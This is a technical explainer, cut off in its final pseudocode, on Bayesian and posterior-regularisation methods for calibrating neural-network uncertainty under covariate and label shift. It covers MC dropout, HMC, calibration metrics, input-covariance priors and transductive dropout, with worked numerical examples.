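# Bayesian and posterior-regularisation approaches to uncertainty under domain shift

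## Domain shift, model uncertainty and how each is measured

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data to which people later apply it. Suppose researchers use patient records and outcomes from one country to train a model that predicts, from age, blood tests and tumour grade, how likely a patient with prostate cancer is to die. Doctors in a second country want to use the model, but privacy rules there let the researchers see only the new patients' ages and test results, not their outcomes. If these patients are generally older than those in the training records, the model may predict their mortality badly but with great confidence, giving doctors little reason to question the prediction. Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020) start from this case in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift* and test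 their method on American and British patient records.

A family of approximate Bayesian methods addresses the misplaced confidence by comparing the unlabelled records from the second country with the training records, and using the difference to change how uncertain the model's predictions are. Their success depends a good deal on the kind of shift, the meaning of "uncertain", and the score the researchers choose.

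### Kinds of shift

The source distribution is the one that supplied the labelled training data. The target distribution is the one the new cases come from. Write x for an input (a patient's record) and y for its label (died or survived). As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, the joint distribution of the two factorises in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

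Under covariate shift, p(x) changes between source and target while p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the target country may have more 80-year-olds than the source country, but an 80-year-old with given test results has the same chance of dying in both. Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same.

An epidemic is the easiest place to see label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but any given X-ray is now more likely to come from someone who has it. If the true prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, then by Bayes' rule the odds of disease given an X-ray rise by a factor of about 53. An X-ray that used to indicate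 a 2% chance of pneumonia now indicates about 52%, but someone who assumed covariate shift would still read it as 2%.

Lipton and colleagues, following earlier work by Schölkopf, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes and label shift with predicting causes from effects. As a rough rule, then, covariate shift fits the mortality model, because age and tumour stage contribute to death, and label shift fits the pneumonia detector, because pneumonia produces the shadow on the X-ray.

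Neither assumption has to hold. The relation p(y | x) can itself change, and both *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describe such changes as prevalent in tabular data, because tables leave out variables that matter. In patient records, for example, if doctors in the second country treat the disease earlier and the records don't show it, patients with identical records in the two countries have different chances of dying. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal this, because the two countries could have the same distribution of records but quite different mortality. As Lipton and colleagues point out, correcting the model from unlabelled data is impossible without some assumption about what source and target share. Chan and colleagues assume covariate shift, so the case for using their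 method on patient records depends on how well that assumption holds.

### The density ratio and a running example

Under covariate shift the whole difference between source and target lies in the inputs. Write s(x) for the source density of an input and t(x) for its target density. The density ratio is

r(x) = t(x) / s(x)

A ratio of 3 means that inputs near x are three times as common in the target as in the source. For any function h, the average of h(x) over the target equals the average of r(x)h(x) over the source, so the ratio lets us compute target averages from source data. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by this ratio, so that errors on source data would count in proportion to how common their inputs are in the target. This works only if s(x) is above zero wherever t(x) is. If the second country has patients aged 95 and the training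 records stop at 90, reweighting the existing records cannot make up for the missing ones.

Chan and colleagues give a one-dimensional example that is simple enough to carry through by hand. Source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 7 and variance 4, and target inputs a normal distribution with mean 11 and variance 4. In both, the label is

y = sin(x)/2 + x/4 + x²/100 + noise

where the noise has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Since the same rule produces the labels on both sides, this is pure covariate shift. The two densities have the same variance, so their normalising constants cancel and only the exponents remain:

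r(x) = exp(−(x − 11)²/8) / exp(−(x − 7)²/8)

= exp([(x − 7)² − (x − 11)²]/8)

= exp((8x − 72)/8)

= exp(x − 9)

The ratio is about 0.14 at x = 7, exactly 1 at x = 9 (halfway between the means), 7.4 at x = 11 and 55 at x = 13. Each one-unit increase in x multiplies the ratio by 2.7.

Chan and colleagues draw 50 points from each distribution. On average, about one source point falls above 11, compared with 25 target points. Around eight target points fall above 13, where there are usually no source points. The model is extrapolating for those eight, so its predictions depend far more on its architecture and training than on any nearby label.

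### Posterior and predictive uncertainty

Ordinary training picks one setting of a network's parameters, θ, and uses it for every prediction. A Bayesian treatment keeps many settings in play. It begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameters before any labels arrive, and combines it with the labelled data D by Bayes' rule to give the posterior p(θ | D), which is proportional to p(D | θ)p(θ). Predictions then average over the posterior:

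p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

Averaging predictions over the posterior can change a classifier's confidence considerably. Classifiers usually compute a raw score and convert it to a probability. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches how a single fitted function can give an extreme score far from the training data, which is then converted to a probability near 1. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the best single θ gives a remote input a score of 6. The logistic function converts that to a probability of 0.998. If the posterior also contains two other, equally plausible settings with scores of −2 and 14, their probabilities are 0.12 and nearly 1. The predicted class stays the same when all three are averaged, but its probability falls to 0.71.

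The spread of a posterior predictive distribution has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels themselves, and epistemic uncertainty from limited knowledge of the right model. For a numerical label the two add up exactly, by the law of total variance:

Var[y | x] = (average over θ of the noise variance) + (variance over θ of the predicted mean)

In the running example, the noise variance is 0.01 at every x, and no amount of data will reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, varies with x. Near x = 7 there are many source points, and every plausible curve has to pass close to them. Near x = 13, curves that fit the data can differ widely, though more labels there would bring them closer together. Because covariate shift leaves p(y | x) unchanged, Chan and colleagues concentrate on epistemic uncertainty.

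For class labels, a similar split uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, instead of variance. Suppose two settings of θ both predict a 50% chance that a patient will die. Their average is 50%, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one predicts 1% and the other 99%, the average is still 50%, but nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic. We can't distinguish these cases from the averaged probability alone.

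The two kinds of uncertainty are less clearly separated than the formulas suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data". For example, if a gene affects survival and nobody records it, its effect looks like noise. If the gene is recorded, the model could learn to predict some of that apparent noise.

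### Variational inference and MC dropout

The integral over θ is intractable for a neural network because θ may have millions of components and the posterior has no simple form. Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member q(θ) of a simpler family. A common family gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, so fitting q means finding a mean and a variance for each weight. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL[q || p], which is the average of log(q/p) under q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

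Nobody can minimise the divergence from q to the posterior directly, because the posterior contains the unknown constant p(D). But Bayes' rule can be rearranged into an identity that gets round the problem:

log p(D) = { E[log p(D | θ)] − KL[q(θ) || p(θ)] } + KL[q(θ) || p(θ | D)]

Here E is an average over q. The left side doesn't depend on q, so whatever raises the quantity in braces must lower the last term by the same amount. The quantity in braces is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, because it can never exceed the log evidence log p(D). Its first part measures fit, and is high when the parameters that are probable under q give high probability to the observed labels. Its second part penalises q for moving away from the prior. The fit term adds up over training examples and the penalty doesn't, so q stays near the prior when there are few labels and depends mainly on the data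 when there are many.

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout provides an approximation of this kind with almost no extra work. Dropout, originally a way to prevent overfitting, deletes a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Each selection is equivalent to setting some columns of the network's weight matrices to zero. Gal and Ghahramani treat the distribution over the resulting matrices as q. They show that ordinary dropout training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) in effect minimises the KL divergence from this q to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probabilistic model over functions. The usual prediction loss corresponds to the fit term, estimated with one random deletion per example, and the weight decay corresponds to the divergence from the prior.

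At prediction time, the user leaves dropout switched on and runs the same input through the network several times. The mean of the outputs is the prediction. Their variance estimates the epistemic part of the predictive variance, and adding the noise variance gives the total. Suppose four passes at x = 11 in the running example return 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The mean is 3.5, compared with 3.46 on the true curve. The variance across passes is 0.05, and adding the noise variance of 0.01 gives a total of 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 0.24. The method is practical because it works on a network already trained with dropout, without retraining.

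### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any good

Evaluating a model's uncertainty estimates on the target domain requires target labels, which are unavailable for the second country in the opening case. Researchers therefore choose a target data set whose labels they know, hide the labels during training and use them only for evaluation.

In this example, the model's averaged probability of death is above one half for all five target patients, so it predicts death for each. The last column is the variance of the predicted probability across posterior samples.

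| Patient | Probability of death | Outcome | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | died | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.9 | died | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0.9 | survived | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 0.6 | died | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.6 | survived | 0.0010 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its fraction correct, weighted by bin size. For example, suppose a model gives three patients a 0.9 probability of death and two others 0.6. If two of the first group and one of the second die, the gaps are 0.23 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.18. Gillis and Trappenberg note a weakness of the measure, which is that with real data the result depends on how the analyst chooses the bins.

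The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Here it is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.36)/5 = 0.27, and lower is better. Log predictive density is the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome, and higher is better. Here it is −0.79, and patient 3 accounts for more than half of the loss. If the model had given that patient a 99.9% chance of death, the Brier term would have risen only from 0.81 to about 1, while the logarithm would have fallen from −2.3 to −6.9. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Both reward sharpness as well as calibration.

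The remaining two measures show whether uncertainty is higher where the model is wrong. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. The model is wrong on patients 3 and 5 and right on patients 1, 2 and 4, which gives six pairs of an error and a correct prediction. The error has the higher variance in every pair except patients 3 and 4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random uncertainties would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

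Suppose a clinic acts on a model's most certain predictions and refers the rest to a specialist. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the error rate among the predictions the clinic acts on, averaged over every possible cutoff, so lower is better. If the third and fifth most certain of five predictions are wrong, the error rates for acting on one to five predictions are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which gives an AURC of 0.20. A perfect ordering of these predictions would give 0.13, and a random one 0.40 on average. AURC also falls when a model makes fewer mistakes, so a comparison between two models mixes accuracy with ordering.

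These measures can disagree. A model that gives every patient a 0.6 chance of death makes the same two mistakes as the model in the table, but it has a better ECE (zero), Brier score (0.24) and log predictive density (−0.67). Yet it is useless for deciding whom to refer, because it gives every patient the same probability and so has an error-prediction AUROC of 0.5.

The converse failure matters more for the methods at issue. If every variance in the table is multiplied by 100, Patient 1's standard deviation goes from one percentage point to ten, and an interval of two standard deviations widens from 0.90 ± 0.02 to 0.90 ± 0.20. A doctor would read those two intervals very differently. But each error that had a higher variance than a correct prediction still has one, so all six comparisons come out as before and the AUROC is still 0.83. AURC is also unchanged, and the same is true of both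 metrics under any rescaling that keeps the order. Chan and colleagues rest much of their case on error-prediction AUROC, with the standard deviation as the score, and write that it "reflects whether the model is well-calibrated". This is wrong, because AUROC tests only ranking, and a model can rank its errors perfectly with intervals ten times too narrow.

ECE, the Brier score and log predictive density would also not detect the change in this table, because for class labels they use only the averaged probability. Detecting it requires checking how often the intervals contain the truth. With numerical labels, the predictive density depends on the variance, so the log score responds sharply. If a prediction in the running example misses the label by 0.5, its log density under a normal predictive distribution is about −48 with variance 0.0025 and −0.73 with variance 0.25, a hundred times larger.

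The same separation appears in measured results. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise sleep stages in mice and tested them on five cohorts that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. One of their corrections was temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant to soften or sharpen its probabilities. On the shifted cohorts, it raised one network's log predictive density from −0.481 to −0.460, a small gain compared with the variation between training runs, and left AURC at 0.054. A deep ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten separately trained copies of that network, cut AURC to 0.027.

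## Why an ordinary approximate posterior fails on shifted data

In the running example, the source points include almost no labels near x = 13, so a model fitted to them should give wide intervals there. Chan and colleagues start from evidence that MC dropout and similar approximations often make such intervals too narrow. There are three main explanations. The approximation may have lost uncertainty that the exact posterior contains. The prior may be wrong for the parameters that the source data leave undetermined. Or the model's independence assumptions may be at fault, because they stop target inputs from affecting the parameters. Better inference would fix only the first of these problems.

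### Approximation error

Chan and colleagues attribute this failure to the approximation. They hold that exact Bayesian inference with appropriate priors would need only the labelled source data to capture all the model uncertainty on target inputs. If so, a closer approximation to the posterior should do better on shifted data.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made that comparison in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats a network's parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior density. It repeatedly gives the particle a random push, simulates its path, corrects for numerical error and records the end point. After enough repetitions, the recorded positions amount to samples from the exact posterior. For a 20-layer image classifier, this took as much computation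 as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, which is too much for practical use, so HMC serves here only as a reference.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares five methods trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) had better accuracy and log-likelihood than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on clean test images, but it was the worst of the five methods on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects. On heavily pixelated images, HMC classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinarily trained network, although HMC had been more than five points ahead on clean images.

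HMC did better at flagging unfamiliar images than at classifying corrupted ones. In the earlier study by Izmailov and colleagues, its confidence scores separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of other objects with an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.853 for the ensemble. For pictures of house numbers, HMC's AUROC was 0.881 and the ensemble's was 0.853.

HMC only approximates exact inference, and the approximation is rough under shift. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared the separate HMC runs that Izmailov's team had released. The runs agreed on 90% of predictions for clean test images but on fewer than 60% for some other data sets, and their accuracy differed by up to eight points on some corruptions. An eight-point difference is much smaller than the 25-point gap on pixelated images, but it makes the exact size of that gap uncertain.

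The comparison also depends on the network's architecture. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested regression networks on regions of the data space missing from the training data. HMC's accuracy was the most robust when the networks used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a different activation function, HMC made much larger errors in wide networks than mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent and normally distributed, did with ReLU.

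Chan and colleagues' claim was about inference with appropriate priors, so none of this refutes it outright. But it does mean that their claim depends heavily on which priors count as appropriate.

### Weights that the source data leave undetermined

Izmailov and colleagues trace HMC's failure to the prior. Their simplest case uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training image. A weight attached to one of these "dead" pixels is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction. Call that weight w and all the other parameters W′. If the prior treats w as independent of the rest, the posterior is

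p(w, W′ | D) ∝ p(D | W′) p(W′) × p(w)

The data D appear only in the part that concerns W′, so the posterior for w is the same as its prior, even after 60,000 labelled images.

A point estimate, by contrast, is the single parameter setting with the highest posterior density. For w, this is the peak of the prior, normally zero. In ordinary training, weight decay pushes w towards that value. Without weight decay, w stays at its starting value, which is usually small.

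Suppose 100 pixels are zero throughout training and noise sets each of them to 0.5 at test time. Give the weights a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the value that Izmailov and colleagues used for MNIST. Each unit in the first hidden layer now receives an extra input equal to the sum of 100 random weights, each multiplied by 0.5. The variance of that sum is

100 × 0.5² × 0.1² = 0.25

which is a standard deviation of 0.5. With a point estimate, the extra input is zero.

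In a linear model, where the weighted sum is the prediction, this does little harm. The random weights average to zero, so the mean prediction does not change. The prediction's variance rises by 0.25, which is appropriate for an input unlike any in the training data.

In a deep network, the sum passes through nonlinear units, and the disturbances no longer cancel. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is −0.5 on the clean image outputs zero. After the corruption, its input is positive in about 16% of posterior samples, and its average output rises to 0.04. For a unit whose clean input was exactly zero, the average output rises to 0.20. Hundreds of units shift like this at once, and later layers receive a pattern that did not occur in training. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that if the other weights are bounded and the corruption is strong enough, the class that a typical sampled network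 predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the digit in the image. Averaging the predictions of many such networks does not recover the digit.

They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Test images | Point estimate | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
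| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Scaling | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

HMC falls furthest behind the point estimate on Gaussian noise and brightness, both of which put non-zero values in the dead pixels. Both its accuracy and its predicted probabilities get worse. In the team's CIFAR-10 tests, HMC's log-likelihood and ECE were better than the point estimate's on average, but much worse than a deep ensemble's at high levels of corruption.

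Dead pixels are an extreme case of a more common problem. The posterior also stays at the prior along any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data, such as the difference between two pixels that always match. To check this, Izmailov and colleagues added noise along the principal components of the training images, which are the directions in which the images vary, ranked by how much. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation lowered HMC's accuracy but hardly affected the point estimate. Along the 50 directions with the most variation, the two methods were about equally robust.

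Small training sets leave more directions undetermined, which lowers HMC's accuracy. With 50 MNIST images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on ordinary test digits, against 66.4% for the point estimate. By 1,000 images, both were at about 90%. However, Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that with 5,000 training images or fewer, Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding non-Bayesian ones. The two findings are compatible. If the sampled networks disagree because their weights are random, their disagreement helps identify unusual inputs, but the average of their answers is a poor guess at an input's class.

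### What the cheaper approximations leave out

Mean-field inference is a cruder approximation than HMC, yet it was at least as accurate on all six corruptions in the table. An example with two pixels that always have the same value in training helps explain this. The labels can determine the sum of the pixels' weights, w₁ + w₂, but not the difference, w₁ − w₂. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and the data fix the sum to within about 0.01. In the exact posterior, the difference keeps its prior variance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

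Mean-field inference must treat the two weights as independent, and the sum of two independent weights can have a small variance only if each weight does. The prior contributes a precision (one over the variance) of 100 and the data contribute 10,000, so the best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/10,100, or about 0.0001. The difference between the weights then has a variance of 0.0002, a hundredth of the correct figure. If the two pixels differ in a target image, the exact posterior gives widely scattered outputs, while the mean-field outputs vary little. Mean-field inference doesn't protect against this scatter when it comes from a single dead pixel, because an independent normal distribution can match the prior exactly.

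MC dropout stays close to a point estimate for another reason. Ordinary training with weight decay leaves the weights on dead pixels near zero, and dropping random units doesn't change that. When those pixels become nonzero, they don't harm the prediction, but they barely change the variance across passes either.

Chan and colleagues are right that approximations that take little compute lose uncertainty that the exact posterior contains. But with independent normal priors, part of that uncertainty comes from random weights that ruin the predictions, so recovering it through better inference alone could make the model less accurate.

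### A prior based on the covariance of the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues respond by changing the prior on the first layer. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, after subtracting their mean. Their EmpCov prior (short for "empirical covariance") gives the weights of each first-layer unit a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive constant. Along a principal component with variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε. A direction with plenty of variation gets a broad prior, and one with none gets only ε. In the example with 100 dead pixels, setting ε to 0.0001 cuts the added variance from 0.25 to 0.0025. The prior uses source inputs only, so it requires neither labels nor target data.

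On MNIST, EmpCov raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3% for a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image. It helped little with brightness or fog, which add roughly the same amount to every pixel and so shift a filter's output by that amount times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior that kept this sum near zero improved results under both corruptions. On CIFAR-10, EmpCov made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, but HMC still did worse than the point estimate when the corruption changed the contrast. Neither heavier-tailed priors nor sharpening the whole posterior removed the problem. Sharpening improved results under noise but worsened them under brightness and stripe corruptions.

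EmpCov in effect treats a feature that never varied in training as irrelevant. It can also fail by giving broad priors to features that varied for a misleading reason. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the class of every training image but gave no information about the class at test time. EmpCov lowered the accuracy of the fully connected network from 90.8% to 87.0%.

The assumption suits black borders better than patient records. Suppose nearly everyone in the source country has the same value on some blood test, and a target patient has a very different one. With a point estimate or an EmpCov prior, that result would have little effect on the prediction, and the interval would stay narrow. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, discuss a similar case, a logistic regression in which one input hardly varies during training. They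 argue that a new value of that input should make the prediction less certain, because the training data are compatible with both low and high values of its coefficient. The source data can't show whether such an input is important, so someone has to decide that from knowledge of the subject.

### When no parameter setting is right

Izmailov and colleagues distinguish their problem from misspecification, in which no setting of the parameters describes the data well. The point estimates showed that their networks contained good solutions, but the posterior was too wide in some directions. A misspecified model can instead have a posterior that is too narrow.

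Suppose someone fits a straight line to the running example and knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. As source labels accumulate, the posterior narrows around the line that fits the source best, y = −0.76 + 0.441x. At x = 11 that line gives 4.09, while the true value is 3.46. With unlimited source data no epistemic uncertainty remains, so the predictive standard deviation is 0.1 and the error is more than six times that. The best line for the target inputs is y = −1.24 + 0.470x. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) states more generally that when a linear model is misspecified, its best coefficients depend on the target distribution of the inputs.

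*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) describes the same narrowing without covariate shift. Given enough data, the standard posterior concentrates on the best-fitting model even if that model is poor, and averaging over the posterior then gives almost the same predictions as a single fit. The paper proposes a posterior that scores parameter settings by how well their average predicts and keeps some spread when no single setting is right. This could reduce overconfidence, but an average that predicts well on source data may still predict poorly on the target.

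Misspecification doesn't always make a posterior too narrow. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compared the standard and predictively oriented posteriors on a seismic imaging problem where the model had the wrong sensor positions. The standard posterior was overconfident near the sensors but wider than the predictively oriented one in the central region. Inflating every variance would have made the standard posterior worse in that region.

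### Why unlabelled inputs leave the posterior unchanged

Unlabelled target inputs might seem an obvious remedy, since they show where the model will have to extrapolate. In the standard model, however, they carry no information about the parameters. Let i run over the labelled source cases and j over the unlabelled target cases. We don't know the target labels, so we have to integrate over every value they might take:

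p(θ | all data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) × ∏ⱼ ∫ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ) dyⱼ

For any θ, the probabilities of all possible labels for an input add up to one, so every integral on the right equals 1. This leaves the prior times the likelihood of the source labels, the same as with no target inputs, so adding even ten million unlabelled patient records would not change the posterior. Variational inference has the same problem because it approximates the same posterior, and Chan and colleagues point out that the unlabelled data play no part in the standard objective.

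The argument assumes that the prior on θ does not depend on the inputs and that θ does not appear in the distribution that generates them. The second assumption fails for a model that describes how each class produces its inputs, p(x | y, θ), because the overall density of x then depends on θ, and unlabelled inputs are informative about θ. The assumption holds for a network that models only p(y | x, θ).

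In the classical model, the rule that turns an input into a predictive variance is fixed once training ends, but the variance still differs from one input to the next. In the linear example with 100 dead pixels, the posterior over the weights was the same before and after the pixels lit up, yet the predictive variance rose by 0.25. Slavutsky and Blei's conclusion that a new test input leaves the predictive uncertainty unaffected in this model is therefore true only of the rule.

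Independence therefore explains why target inputs can't correct a bad posterior under the standard model. The posterior would need no correction if inference were exact and the prior were good, but neither is usually true for neural networks. This is the reason to use target inputs, which requires adding something to the standard model. Chan and colleagues add a penalty to the variational objective, while Slavutsky and Blei let the prior depend on the new inputs.

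### Posterior width and predictive uncertainty

Both of those changes act on the distribution over parameters. A wider distribution over parameters does not always give a wider predictive distribution, though, because the network's learned features matter too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, studied this in graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input and predict its chemical properties. Their networks computed a list of 64 features z in the ordinary way and used a Bayesian treatment only for the final layer, which forms a weighted sum of the features. With a mean-field posterior, the epistemic variance of a prediction is approximately

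z₁²σ₁² + z₂²σ₂² + … + z₆₄²σ₆₄²

where σ₁ is the posterior standard deviation of the first weight, and so on.

Choi and colleagues found that predictive uncertainty fell as they added training data, even though the posterior became wider. In the usual account, more data make predictions more certain by narrowing the posterior. The average standard deviation of the weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the data to 0.11 with 20%. Over the same range, the networks' features shifted towards the weights with low variance.

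An invented case with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and both features equal 4. The variance of the prediction is then 2 × 16 × 0.0025 = 0.08. If the standard deviations change to 0.02 and 0.20, which average 0.11, and the features change to 5 and 0.5, the variance falls to 25 × 0.0004 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02. The prediction is more certain even though the posterior is wider on average.

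To test whether the alignment of features and weights was a cause, Choi and colleagues added penalties that disrupted it. Predictive uncertainty rose and accuracy fell. The penalties also changed the size and sparsity of the features, so they don't claim that alignment is the only cause. They also don't claim to have overturned the theory that exact posteriors narrow with more data, because they measured a mean-field approximation on top of features learned from the same data.

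The test sets involved no deliberate shift, so the experiments don't show how alignment behaves on a target population. But the variance formula suggests one way a network of this type could be overconfident there. If an unusual target input produces small features, or features that mainly multiply low-variance weights, the predicted uncertainty will be low even if the input is far from the source data. Widening the posterior for the other weights would barely change that uncertainty.

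## Raising posterior variance where target data lie outside the source data

Chan and colleagues penalise a network for low output variance at target inputs and high output variance at source inputs. The penalty acts directly on predictive uncertainty, regardless of how wide the posterior over the weights is. They based it on posterior regularisation, which language researchers developed for a different problem.

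### Constraints on a posterior

Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, wanted to train models to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, with few or no labelled sentences. Their example is a hidden Markov model, in which each word's tag depends only on the tag before it. Without labels, such a model may pick up common but irrelevant patterns, and its categories need not match nouns and verbs. The researcher knows facts that would help, such as that a sentence should have at least one verb, but this constraint is hard to express as a prior on the model's parameters. Building the constraint into the model would destroy its simple structure, because the tag at each position would depend on whether a verb appeared anywhere else.

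Ganchev and colleagues apply the requirement to the distribution over tags instead. Let X be the sentences, Y their unknown tags and Q the set of distributions over Y that average at least one verb per sentence. Training then maximises

log-likelihood of θ − (smallest KL[q(Y) || p(Y | X, θ)] for any q in Q)

If the model gives a sentence a 50% chance of having no verbs, a 40% chance of one and a 10% chance of two, the average is 0.6 verbs. Multiplying the second probability by √5 and the third by 5, then rescaling all three to add up to one, gives the closest distribution that averages one verb: 26.4%, 47.2% and 26.4%. The training algorithm refits θ to these adjusted probabilities, computes new ones and repeats. Because the constraint holds only on average, the sentence still has a 26.4% chance of having no verbs.

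In this method θ is still a single best setting. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, extended the idea to distributions over whole models. They start by writing Bayes' rule as a minimisation problem. Of all possible distributions q over θ, the posterior is the one that minimises

KL[q(θ) || p(θ)] − E[log p(D | θ)]

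This is the ELBO with its sign reversed, and with q no longer restricted to a simple family, so it equals KL[q(θ) || p(θ | D)] apart from a constant. It is then easy to add a second term:

minimise KL[q(θ) || p(θ | D)] + Ω(q)

Here Ω can be any penalty on q, and setting it to zero recovers Bayes' rule. Zhu and colleagues use an Ω that encourages a classifier to separate its training examples by a wide margin. Chan and colleagues restrict q to a variational family and make Ω depend on the unlabelled target inputs. This lets those inputs affect the posterior, which they don't do in the standard model.

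The general form does not specify whether target inputs should make a model more or less confident. *Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* starts from the same obstacle but minimises the entropy of predictions on target inputs, which makes those predictions more confident. Chan and colleagues instead reduce confidence on target inputs, because they take an input's presence in the target data as a sign that the source data may represent it poorly.

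### Turning variance into a predicted tag

Chan and colleagues tag every source input 0 and every target input 1, and use the variance of the network's output to predict the tag. If the variance at an input is v, the predicted tag is

ẑ = 1 − 1/(1 + v) = v/(1 + v)

The predicted tag ẑ is 0 when the variance v is 0, one half when v is 1, and close to 1 when v is very large. If we treat ẑ as the probability that the input came from the target, the variance equals the odds, ẑ/(1 − ẑ).

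The penalty is the cross-entropy between predicted and actual tags, the usual loss for a two-class problem. A source input contributes −log(1 − ẑ) and a target input −log ẑ. In terms of the variance, these are

source input: log(1 + v)

target input: log(1 + 1/v)

In the running example, the four dropout passes at x = 11 returned 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8, with a variance of 0.05. The predicted tag is 0.05/1.05, or 0.048. A source input with this variance adds 0.05 to the penalty, and a target input adds 3.04. Raising the variance to 0.06 increases the source input's penalty by 0.01 and reduces the target input's by 0.17. A target input with low variance therefore has a strong effect on training.

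In the general form, the divergence from the posterior limits how far the variance can rise. Suppose three parameter settings have equal posterior probability and predict 3, 4 and 5 at a single target input, so the variance is 0.67. Adding the penalty with a weight of 1 changes the best probabilities from a third each to about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which raises the variance to 0.80. The penalty alone would put all the probability on 3 and 5, for a variance of 1, but moving that far from the posterior would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the penalty. The prediction of 4 loses probability only because it is in the middle, not because of anything in the data.

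### The transductive dropout algorithm

Transductive dropout applies the penalty to MC dropout. Ordinary MC dropout uses the same dropout rate for every input, which limits how far the variance can differ between source and target. Chan and colleagues therefore add a second network that sets the main network's dropout rate for each input, and they train the two networks together.

The pseudocode below uses λ for the weight of the penalty and M for the number of passes.

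```
given:  source pairs (x, y), target inputs x
        main network f, rate network g, weight λ, passes M

repeat:
    take a batch S of source pairs and a batch T of target inputs
    for every input x in S and T:
        rate = g(x)
        for k = 1 to M:
            out[k] = f(x) with random deletions at this rate
        mean(x) = average of out
        v(x)    = average of (out[k] - mean(x))^2
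        tag(x)  = v(x) / (1 + v(x))

    fit     =   sum over S of (y - mean(x))^2
    penalty = - sum over S of log(1 - tag(x))
              - sum over T of log(tag(x))

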